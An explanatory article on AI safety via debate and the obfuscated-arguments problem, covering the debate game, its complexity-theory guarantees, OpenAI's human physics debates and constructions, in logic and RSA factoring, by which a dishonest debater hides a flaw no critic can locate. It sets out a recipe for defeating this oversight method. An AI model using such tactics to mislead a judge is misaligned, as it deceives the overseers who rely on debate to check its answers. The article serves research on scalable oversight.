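# The Obfuscated-Arguments Problem in AI Safety via Debate

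## What AI safety via debate is meant to do

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and checking AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge weaker than either of them decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two years later, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious difficulty called the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater defending a wrong answer can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. How much this damages the method depends on what debate was meant to achieve.

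Training an AI system usually requires someone to give feedback on its answers. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that feedback is to give. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to imitate. For others, a person could not do the task but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. Harder still are tasks where the answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice even when looking at the finished product. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

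Such cases have since become more pressing. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out an entire quantitative social science project. The agent makes many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and its instructions leave some requirements unstated (for instance, that it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and report only the most surprising one). Even an expert would struggle to judge the resulting paper and code directly. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect it to get harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens, so Google DeepMind's approach uses AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Debate does this by having a second AI system critique the first.

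### The game

In the simplest version, a debate runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. Nothing forces them to disagree, and two honest debaters may well give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour the debater whose true statements were the most useful.
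5. One side's gain is the other side's loss. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum, and each debater's only aim in it is to win.

Training repeats this many times and adjusts the debaters towards whatever wins. The debaters are normally two copies of one model, an approach called self-play, which AlphaZero used to become superhuman at Go. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might get away with false claims that its opponent could not refute.

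A single debate doesn't prove much. Barnes told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that a transcript in which one side seems to win is evidence only if the other side was raising the relevant criticisms. The game is meant to provide a training signal. If the method works, a model trained for long enough to win debates ends up giving correct answers. After training, users can stop at step 2 and take the answer. A person doesn't have to judge every training debate, because another model can learn to imitate human verdicts. It is less clear whether a weaker model can replace the human judge altogether, and the title of a 2026 paper is discouraging: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

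The case for debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, they hope that the game's Nash equilibria (where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone) are ones where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

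"AI safety via debate" gave only preliminary evidence for its central claim. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. One was assigned the true digit, and the other could choose any false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 88.9% of the time from six pixels that the debaters chose. Much of this improvement depended on the debaters' commitment to a digit. When the dishonest debater could change its answer during the debate, and won on any wrong guess by the judge, accuracy fell to 74.4%. This is decent evidence that holding debaters to a definite claim helps. It seems to me a weak test of the central claim, though, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel and six pixels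 are too few for anyone to lose track of an error.

### One path down the tree

Debate is meant to save effort by letting the judge decide without hearing the entire case for an answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would choose Bali after Bob's first statement but Alaska after Alice's objection, so the debate should end only when one side has no reply that it expects to change the verdict. The debaters follow a single line of argument, about the passport, and never discuss others, such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer.

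In recursive debate, a debater splits its claim into subclaims that it says together imply the claim. Each way of splitting a claim is called a decomposition. Splitting the subclaims in turn produces an argument tree, with the original claim at the top and leaves at the bottom that are small enough for the judge to check. Each round, the debaters choose one disputed subclaim as the topic of the next round. Under the rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set out in *Writeup* for debates between people, whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the whole debate.

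*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system has written a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program's code) and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the value by tracing through the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, claiming that the library does not behave as the author described. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version running in production differs from the documented one. A human judge can then decide the debate by checking the production version, without having understood the pull request or even read most of it.

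Debate is meant to let a judge assess a whole tree of claims by checking one leaf. Suppose the top claim is false, but its subclaims would imply it if they were all true. Then at least one subclaim is false. The critic picks a false one, and its opponent has to defend it with further subclaims, at least one of which is also false. This continues until they reach a false leaf, which the judge recognises. If everything in the tree is true, every path the critic can take ends at a true leaf. Barnes described the arrangement to Filan as one debater having a tree in its head while the other looks for a flawed leaf. If a capable critic searches for a flaw and ends up at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the whole tree.

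Debate can save the judge a great deal of work. If every claim splits into $q$ subclaims and the tree is $d$ levels deep, exploring the whole tree takes time $q^d$, as Li and colleagues note. With two subclaims per claim and 20 levels, the tree has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, leaves, and the judge sees only one of them.

Counting prime numbers shows the same thing with exact steps. In a small example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight) and supports this by claiming that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that only four are. To defend the five, the dishonest debater has to claim, among other things, that two of them are greater than 5. Only 7 is, which the judge can confirm by checking the numbers from 6 to 10. Irving and colleagues give the general version. Alice states the number of primes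 in a range and in its lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until a single number is left for the judge to test. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 halvings, and the judge only has to add and subtract before the final test.

### The guarantee in complexity theory

To describe how powerful debate could be, Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory, which groups yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Exponential time allows something like $2^n$ steps. The table lists five classes that come up repeatedly in work on debate, each containing all those above it.

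| Class | Which yes-or-no questions belong to it |
|---|---|
| P | Those that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time |
| NP | Those where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time |
| MA | As NP, except that the checker may use random choices and has to be right only with high probability |
| PSPACE | Those that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
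| NEXP | Those where every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time |

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates NP with the standard example of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Finding such an assignment may be very hard, but checking one is easy, so an AI system that has found one can prove its answer to a much weaker judge.

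A judge working alone can answer the questions in P, and a judge who checks proofs from one AI system can handle NP. Adding an opponent goes further. In a debate with two moves about a question $q$, Alice makes a statement $x$, Bob makes a reply $y$, and the judge $H$ accepts or rejects. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

that is, when there is some statement she can make that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas cover everything in PSPACE. This is the main theoretical result of 2018: for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many steps, gives the right answer. Go with a limit on the number of turns is a PSPACE problem,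 and it conveys the idea well. A novice cannot evaluate the moves of two masters, but can check that they follow the rules and can count the score at the end. Barnes and colleagues later raised the limit from PSPACE to NEXP by allowing cross-examination, in which a debater puts questions to earlier copies of its opponent.

Such a guarantee requires both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater defending a correct answer can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending an incorrect answer cannot win against a good opponent. If completeness fails, training may penalise correct answers, and debate becomes much less useful. A failure of soundness is more dangerous because training then rewards falsehoods that win. The 2018 game has both properties under optimal play.

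Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. Their theorem requires a judge who is limited but never mistaken, and debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (Irving among them) now describe the assumption of unlimited computing power as too strong. Separately, Lechner and colleagues argue that most theoretical work on debate assumes the debaters already know how the judge decides, and that the existence of a winning strategy does not mean training will find it. They construct cases in which adversarial debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. They also prove that each wrong verdict by the judge can lead to several wrong answers by the model. These findings are a good reason not to read the theorem as a prediction about training. The obfuscated-arguments problem concerns a narrower question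 that they leave open, which is whether an honest debater who fully knows the rules has a winning move it can find.

### What the critic has to be able to do

In each of these examples, the judge needs the critic to choose where to look. The critic picks the range with the miscounted primes, or the step in the trace that relies on the wrong library version. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The critic claims that the proof first breaks down on page 1729, at Lemma 23.8. By naming the first mistake, the critic accepts everything before it, so it cannot switch to an earlier lemma when the proof's defender answers. The dispute then narrows to a single inference, which a judge who knows some basic logic may be able to check even without knowing what all the words in it mean.

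A critic with unlimited computing power can always find where a flawed argument fails, if necessary by checking every leaf of the argument tree. In a tree of 1,048,576 leaves with a single false one, a critic that picked branches at random would reach the false leaf about once in a million debates.

Under the rules Barnes and colleagues describe, the judge treats an argument as correct if the opposing debater cannot show a flaw in it, even if that debater knows the argument is wrong. Recursive debate therefore assumes that whenever an argument is wrong, the opponent can point to the flaw.

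## The human debates in which the problem was found

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. People who understood physics debated before a judge who didn't, and this difference in knowledge stood in for the gap between a future AI system and its overseer. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson would encourage lazy and incorrect answers. If they could find rules that rewarded human experts for honesty, similar rules might work for training AI systems. They described this work in early 2020. That December, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem in a follow-up, *Debate update*.

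In each debate, one person honestly defended the correct answer while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team ran some debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, changed the rules to block them, and repeated the process. Their target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most 10 minutes on a debate. They did not publish the number of debates or the judges' accuracy.

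### The questions and the judges

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. They looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single insight would settle. The debaters also had to know why their answer was correct. A question about slinkies failed this test because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could easily explain why.

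One of the team's favourite subjects was melting icebergs. In *Icebergs in Baths*, neorich, a user of an online physics forum, gives the book's version. Three baths are full to the brim, and an iceberg floats in each. One iceberg contains an air bubble, another contains unfrozen water, and the third contains an iron railway spike. When the ice melts, the first two baths stay exactly full and the level in the third falls. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so ice melts into the same volume of water it had been displacing. The spike also displaces its own weight in water while the ice holds it up. Once it sinks, it displaces only its own volume of water, which is much less.

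Another question concerned a train on a circular track. It appears to be the puzzle 15ongm quotes in *conservation of angular momentum energy question*, about a streetcar that coasts without friction around a large circle and then switches to a smaller one. The solver has to decide whether the car speeds up, slows down or keeps the same speed. According to a UCSB (University of California, Santa Barbara) answer key for a *Thinking Physics* question called "Switch", it keeps the same speed. The rails push the car at right angles to its motion, so they don't change its speed. The tempting mistake is to compare the car to a skater who spins faster by pulling in her arms. The team also used a question about a ball on a string attached to a pole.

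The team originally planned to show debate transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It would then compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen no arguments and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers hurried, and debates remained unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each and could question the debaters.

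Workers hired through another platform, Positly, also gave poor judgements, which Barnes and Christiano attributed at least partly to inattention or weak critical reasoning. They therefore introduced a screening test that required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who might have solved the debate questions unaided. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders to play the dishonest side in debates, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. By then, judges had five minutes to decide the final round. She wanted people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy should win.

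### How the dishonest side cheated, and the rules that answered it

The earliest debates had few rules. The debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the dishonest one could usually avoid committing to a definite claim. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what varying density meant and asked a new question in return to try to take control of the debate. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered.

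Barnes told Filan that more careful reading would not fix this. Someone listening to two physicists who each claim to have found a flaw in the other's reasoning cannot tell which claim to pursue. The team therefore adopted recursive debate. Both debaters wrote an argument of two to four claims at the same time, then objected to parts of each other's. A debater had to concede or challenge every objection, and the next round took up one of the challenged ones. Having both sides build an argument also addressed the honest debater's tendency to do worse when the dishonest one had set the framework for the question and the honest one could only attack it.

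The new structure made another trick possible. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false, and the honest debater, who had to choose one claim to dispute, had no false claim to choose. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer was better, given everything both sides had said in that round. The honest debater could choose that question as the next topic and explain there why the implication was misleading. They also had judges compare two answers to a question instead of deciding whether a claim was true, since it is unclear how to classify a claim such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king.

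Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement doesn't, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack. With 250 characters for a whole argument, the honest debater struggled to explain the switch to a judge who was new to the concept of displacement.

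The remedy was cross-examination, which Barnes told Filan was the rule she was most pleased with. In a debate between AI systems, the software would save a copy of a debater each time it made a statement. The opponent could later question that copy, which would have no access to anything that happened after the statement. In the iceberg debate, for example, the honest side asks whether "displacement" covers the air as well as the ice.

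- If the copy answers that it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water.
- If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If the answer changes when the honest debater repeats the question, the judge sees the contradiction.

The team couldn't save a copy of a human debater, so they devised substitutes. A debater surprised by an answer could go back to the point where the disputed term first appeared and continue the debate differently from there. Or a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement could answer the question.

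When a debater was picked at random to choose the next topic, the dishonest one could keep choosing the same question, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could assess. Barnes and Christiano began deducting a small part of a debater's score for each choice of topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions, because exposing the mistake wins back more points than were lost. A dishonest debater searching for a mistake in a sound argument keeps losing points without finding one. The debate ends if neither side is willing to take another deduction.

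The last two fixes dealt with uncertainty. Suppose the honest probability of some claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge simply rewards whoever was closer to what turned out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and training would teach debaters to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score for stating its real probability. A common version scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The honest debater's average lead is then

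$$0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 0.086.$$

The exaggerator gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so habitual exaggeration leads to a clear net loss.

The remaining difficulty arose when claims depended on one another. Suppose the dishonest debater's case rests on two claims, A and B, and the honest debater knows that they can't both be true but not which is false. If the honest debater gave each a probability of 50%, a judge who treated them as independent would infer a 25% chance that both are true. The new rule had each debater assume, when answering, that the earlier answers in the same argument were correct. The honest debater could then give A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of zero if A is true. This shows the judge that the argument fails, though not which claim is false.

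### A mistake nobody could point to

Most of these rules help an honest debater who already knows what is wrong. Payment for choosing a topic is the clearest case. Barnes explained to Filan that it works because the debaters know which of the alleged mistakes is real, while a judge would only be guessing. During the 2019 debates, the team came across an argument where the debaters didn't know which one was real.

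The question was which of two pipes would squirt water farther, and Barnes was arguing both sides. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, according to which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster (assuming no change in height). The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had a higher pressure, which should make its water squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the step that failed.

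A judge might still have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, which is shorter and quite convincing. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on the judge weighing two large arguments against each other, because this is less likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

By December 2020 the rules included all the fixes above, but the difficulty remained. Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for the questions about the iceberg, the train track and the ball, each built to defend a wrong answer. In one tree, the dishonest debater defends the answer "It speeds up" by answering "yes" to two subquestions, which together are supposed to imply that conclusion. Each subquestion has further subquestions beneath it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so the tree must contain a bad answer or a bad inference, but at every early branch it is unclear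 which half contains it. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node.

The rules don't help the honest debater much here. It can accept a penalty to choose the next topic, but it has no good reason to prefer one branch to the other. It can cross-examine, but the dishonest debater can answer clearly and consistently, because no part of the argument has to be vague. Its honest probabilities only reflect its uncertainty. One commenter pointed out that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater's probabilities were those of someone who knew only that the overall claim was false and doubted every part equally.

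Barnes and Christiano thought they could use a general recipe to build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying. They also found such arguments in free-form debates, so the problem wasn't just a product of their elaborate rules. In those debates, it was harder to tell how much the arguments helped the dishonest side, because it also had plenty of simpler ways to cause confusion.

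Irving and others had already raised the possibility, years earlier, that debate could fail when the best move is too hard to compute. In the human debates, researchers observed that a dishonest debater can often create such a situation in plain language, in arguments about ordinary mechanics, without looking obviously dishonest.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

The experiments are good evidence that the problem can arise, but rather poor evidence of how often it does. The team used some contractors but worked mostly with internal debaters and judges while it was still finding easy ways to make the debate rules fail. Barnes played both sides of the pipe debate, which was fairly reasonable because it resembles self-play and each side knew everything the other knew. But her failure to find the flaw doesn't show that a better physicist would have failed.

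The obvious check would be to give the trees to other experts and see whether they could find the mistakes. When a commenter asked whether anyone had done this, Barnes replied, "Not systematically", and said she would be excited for people to try. She added that AI systems might be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it, so a reassuring result with human debaters would not rule out the problem with AI debaters.

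Barnes was even more cautious when she spoke to Filan in 2021. She said the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters could do this. They had constructed some arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone with practice could probably become good at making them. In mechanics, she could sometimes sense that an argument was suspicious, because an approach based on energy is usually simpler than one based on forces. In quantum physics, she would have had no idea which kinds of argument were reasonable. She was pessimistic about the problem but didn't think others had to be, given the evidence.

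No one appears to have published a replication with human debaters and long technical arguments. Later experiments have mostly used a different kind of task. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that repeatable tests of whether non-experts can supervise experts are difficult to design, so researchers often use reading comprehension with long texts instead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for instance, the debaters could read a text that the judges, some of them human, could not see, and they could support their claims with verified quotations. The debaters' advantage in such a task is access to a passage, and a well-chosen quotation may be enough to expose a false claim. A dishonest debater has much less opportunity to hide an error in a long chain of inferences, so success on this task is weak evidence that debate can handle the physics trees.

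In an online discussion in 2025, Barnes called it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built sturdier arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If so, the debates may have made the problem look harder to avoid than it is.

For future experiments, she favoured better-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding standard of success, such as reaching the right answer very reliably. She was less keen on testing whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin, because that requires many debates, which leaves few resources for each one and makes them shallow.

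## How an argument can hide its error from both debaters

In the physics debates, the honest debater sometimes knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't fault any particular step. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments and describe them by four properties:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps makes the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a critic is unlikely to reach a flaw by exploring it in any simple way, such as picking branches at random.
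- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

The critic could win if the argument were short enough to check every step, if it had so many flaws that the critic could find one by chance, or if the critic knew where a flaw was.

A critic who guesses where an argument is wrong is more likely to be right if it has many flaws. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it, but at most 49 meet that test. A dishonest debater who says that 66 meet it must be wrong about at least 17, so a critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim. If the debater says that only 50 meet it, just one of those subclaims may be false. A random pick then has a 1-in-50 chance of finding it, and the critic has to check all 50 papers to be sure. In an obfuscated argument, the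 critic has to guess correctly at every level of the tree.

The dishonest debater does not have to know where the error is. Planting a known mistake would be risky in this kind of debate, because the debaters are normally copies of one model. Barnes told Filan (2021) that they would also share activations (the signals inside a neural network), so the honest copy should know what the dishonest copy is planning to answer. A debater that doesn't know where its mistake is can't reveal the location, and it only has to keep making claims that are each probably true.

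Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dishonest debater who has a strategy that takes little computation, but which the honest debater can beat only by solving a problem that would take an infeasible amount. The dishonest debater does this by splitting an easy question into hard subclaims, whereas decomposition is supposed to split a hard question into easier ones. In the prime-counting debate, for example, the honest debater could count the primes in each half of the range, so each split brought the dispute closer to the error.

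### A recipe for building one

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for making obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater starts with an answer it has to defend, true or false, and proceeds as follows.

1. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure the subclaim is substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help to support the answer.
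3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Whichever of these the critic disputes, defend it in the same way.

Suppose a company's accounts contain one wrong entry. The critic knows the profit for the year is wrong because it doesn't match the change in the bank balance. The dishonest debater defends the figure with two claims: the entries from January to June are correct, and if they are, the figure for the year is correct too. An honest accountant might well divide the work in the same way. The wrong entry is equally likely to be in either half of the year, so the critic doesn't know which claim to dispute. If it disputes the first, the dishonest debater makes the same kind of argument about January to March, and so on down to single entries.

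The dishonest debater benefits whenever the critic guesses wrong. If the critic disputes a true claim, the dishonest debater can safely defend it. The false claim the critic passed over goes unchallenged, and the rest of the argument can rely on it. After many rounds, according to Barnes and Christiano, the debater is either defending something true or has collected a large number of relevant false claims that it is allowed to assume. With enough of those, it can easily defend a false answer.

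Whether this works depends on what the critic knows. If the critic in the example had monthly bank statements, it could find the month with the wrong entry at once, but the balances at the start and end of the year show only that the total is wrong. Barnes was in a similar position in the debate about the two pipes, because her argument from perpetual motion had no step in common with the one from Bernoulli's principle. More generally, Barnes and Christiano expect this problem when a model has learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly, but its opponent builds an argument structured so differently that those concepts don't help to find the flaw.

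### An exact version in logic

It's hard to check whether a claim about accounts or water pipes is 50% likely, so Barnes and Christiano also give an example in formal logic, where one can prove that the error is equally likely to be in any leaf.

In logic, "$A$ implies $F$", written $A \Rightarrow F$, is false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false. In every other case it counts as true, even if $A$ and $F$ have nothing to do with each other. Let $F$ be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. It picks some other claim $A$ that, as far as either debater can tell, is 50% likely to be true, and asserts

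1. $A$
2. $A \Rightarrow F$

Together these imply $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of them is false. If $A$ is true, the second is false, and if $A$ is false, the first is false. The critic can't tell which, because it doesn't know whether $A$ is true.

The dishonest debater then picks two more claims, $B$ and $C$, each also 50% likely to be true and unrelated to $A$. It uses $B$ to defend the first assertion and $C$ to defend the second:

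- (1.1) $B \Rightarrow A$
- (1.2) $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- (2.1) $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- (2.2) $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

The first pair implies $A$, and the second pair implies $A \Rightarrow F$. Every inference in the tree is valid, so a critic who checks the reasoning from one level to the next will find no error. The error must be in a leaf. The table shows which leaf is false in each possible case, given that $F$ is false. "Either" means the claim's truth makes no difference.

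| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Leaf 1.1 | Leaf 1.2 | Leaf 2.1 | Leaf 2.2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true | 1/4 |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true | 1/4 |
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true | 1/4 |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** | 1/4 |

Exactly one leaf is false in every row, and each leaf is equally likely to be the false one. Each leaf rules out one row. Leaf 1.1, for instance, is the claim that if $B$ is true then so is $A$, which rules out the row where $A$ is false and $B$ is true. Together, the four leaves rule out every row. One row must be the actual case, so one leaf must be false, but to find it the critic would have to know whether $A$ is true, and then whether $B$ or $C$ is.

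The dishonest debater defends $A$ with $B \Rightarrow A$ instead of simply asserting $B$ because $A$ might be true. In that case $B \Rightarrow A$ and leaf 1.2 are also true, so the defence contains no errors. Asserting $B$ on its own would risk adding a falsehood to a part of the tree that had none. Suppose the debater did this throughout a ten-level tree, defending every claim with an unrelated claim that has a 50% chance of being true and the assertion that the unrelated claim implies the original one. About a third of the leaves would then be false, so a critic that chose branches at random would reach a false leaf in about a third of debates. This is why the recipe calls for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right.

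With the careful construction, the dishonest debater can continue to any depth. To defend a claim $X$, it picks a new 50% claim $D$ and asserts $D \Rightarrow X$ and $(D \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$. If $X$ is true, so are both assertions. If $X$ is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether $D$ is true. A false starting claim therefore always leads to exactly one false leaf. After ten levels there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. The critic has to make ten choices with nothing to guide it, so on average it reaches the false leaf once in 1,024 debates.

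At that depth, each leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true. An honest debater who is asked about a particular leaf can only say that there is a very small chance that it's wrong. If a judge treated the leaves as independent, it would estimate the chance that all of them are true as

$$\left(\frac{1023}{1024}\right)^{1024} \approx 0.37,$$

although both debaters know that it is zero.

The recipe depends heavily on keeping the critic close to 50-50 at each branch. A critic that picked the right branch 70% of the time would reach the false leaf in about 3% of ten-level debates, and one that picked it 90% of the time would reach it in about 35%. Even a modest ability to sense which claims are suspicious therefore helps a great deal, but it doesn't make debate reliable, since the 90% critic would still lose most debates.

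### An easy question split into hard ones

In a real debate, the judge has to be able to check the leaves. The logic example doesn't ensure this, because there is no reason why $B \Rightarrow A$ should be easier to check than $A$ itself. Barnes and Christiano have another example, about factoring, in which a judge can check any leaf with a single division.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Such numbers are used in cryptography because recovering the primes from the product is very hard. Suppose the debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The answer is yes, and the honest debater can show this quickly without finding a factor.

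A smaller number shows how this is possible. By Fermat's little theorem, if $N$ is an odd prime, then dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 1. For $N = 77$, the remainder is 9, so 77 is not prime, but the remainder gives no obvious hint that 77 is 7 times 11. A computer can do the same calculation for a 617-digit number with a few thousand multiplications. Some composite (non-prime) numbers pass this test, so practical tests are more elaborate, but they too can show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

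The dishonest debater claims that there are no factors. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so it is enough to claim that there is none in that range. The debater picks a number $X$ within the range and asserts:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to $X$.
2. It has no prime factor between $X$ and its square root.

Exactly one of these is false, because only the smaller of the two primes is below the square root. For 77, the range runs from 2 to 8, and if $X$ is 5, the second assertion is false because 7 is a factor. Anyone can see this for 77, but for RSA-2048 the honest debater doesn't know which assertion to dispute. The other debater chooses $X$ so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side of it. $X$ need not be in the middle of the range. For instance, people who make such numbers usually choose two primes of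 about the same length, and a critic who knew this would expect the factor to be near the top.

The dishonest debater splits whichever interval the critic disputes in two and again claims that neither half contains a factor. After about a thousand splits, the interval contains a single number, and the judge can check the claim by dividing RSA-2048 by it. The debate is a manageable length, but the full tree of claims has around $10^{308}$ leaves, of which one is false.

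A critic that always knew which interval to dispute could factor the number. Someone could run the debate against it, write down which interval it chose each time, and have the prime factor after about a thousand choices. If factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible, so is reliably winning this debate by finding the flaw. The dishonest debater does almost no work, since it says "no factor here" every time. The honest debater can still present the primality test as its own argument, but the test doesn't help it locate the flaw in its opponent's argument.

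*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, uses a version of this example in which the intervals cover every number up to the composite one. Both primes are then in the range, so up to two of the claims about intervals can be false. The post models what an AI system can work out quickly as an oracle, which answers questions in a single step and here may answer "I don't know". That is the accurate answer to a question about any particular interval, but the dishonest debater confidently answers "no". This is nearly always true of the number, but it misrepresents what the debater knows every time. The post explores whether a critic could expose this by planting questions to which the critic knows the answer.

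Barnes and Christiano offer the RSA example only as a simplified illustration. They don't believe it would defeat debate in practice, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. It still shows that an easy question can have a decomposition whose leaves are each easy to check but whose error is infeasible to find.

It is much less clear how many questions have decompositions like this. One reader of the 2024 post noted that the dishonest debater must spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with factors, but the reader thought it might often be difficult, and that people might be able to recognise when it is. The reader suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about the correctness of a primality test, to see whether some obstacle appears. The reply was that weak versions of the problem are common. For example, if the task is to find the best of something,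 a debater may give its best answer so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. The critic can usually deal with this by spending more resources. Factoring is different because the critic learns very little from a partial search, so there is a wide gap between having nothing and having a factor. I find this distinction helpful for thinking about the physics trees. If an expert can rule out half of a tree after an hour's work, the argument is merely long. Nobody seems to have measured how much an expert can rule out.

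### Tactics that look similar

A dishonest debater can mislead a judge in many other ways, some of which also involve long or confusing arguments. In each tactic below, the honest debater knows what is wrong or could easily find out.

Ambiguity comes closest in form to an obfuscated argument. As in the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater asserts some claim $X$ and also that $X$ implies their answer, then interprets $X$ in whichever way supports the assertion under attack. These assertions have the same form as $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. Barnes agreed with Filan that this is much like the motte-and-bailey fallacy, where someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, defends a more modest one. But once cross-examination has fixed the meaning of $X$, an honest debater who understands the subject can see which assertion fails. In the logic and factoring examples, every term already has one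 precise meaning, so cross-examination has no ambiguity to remove.

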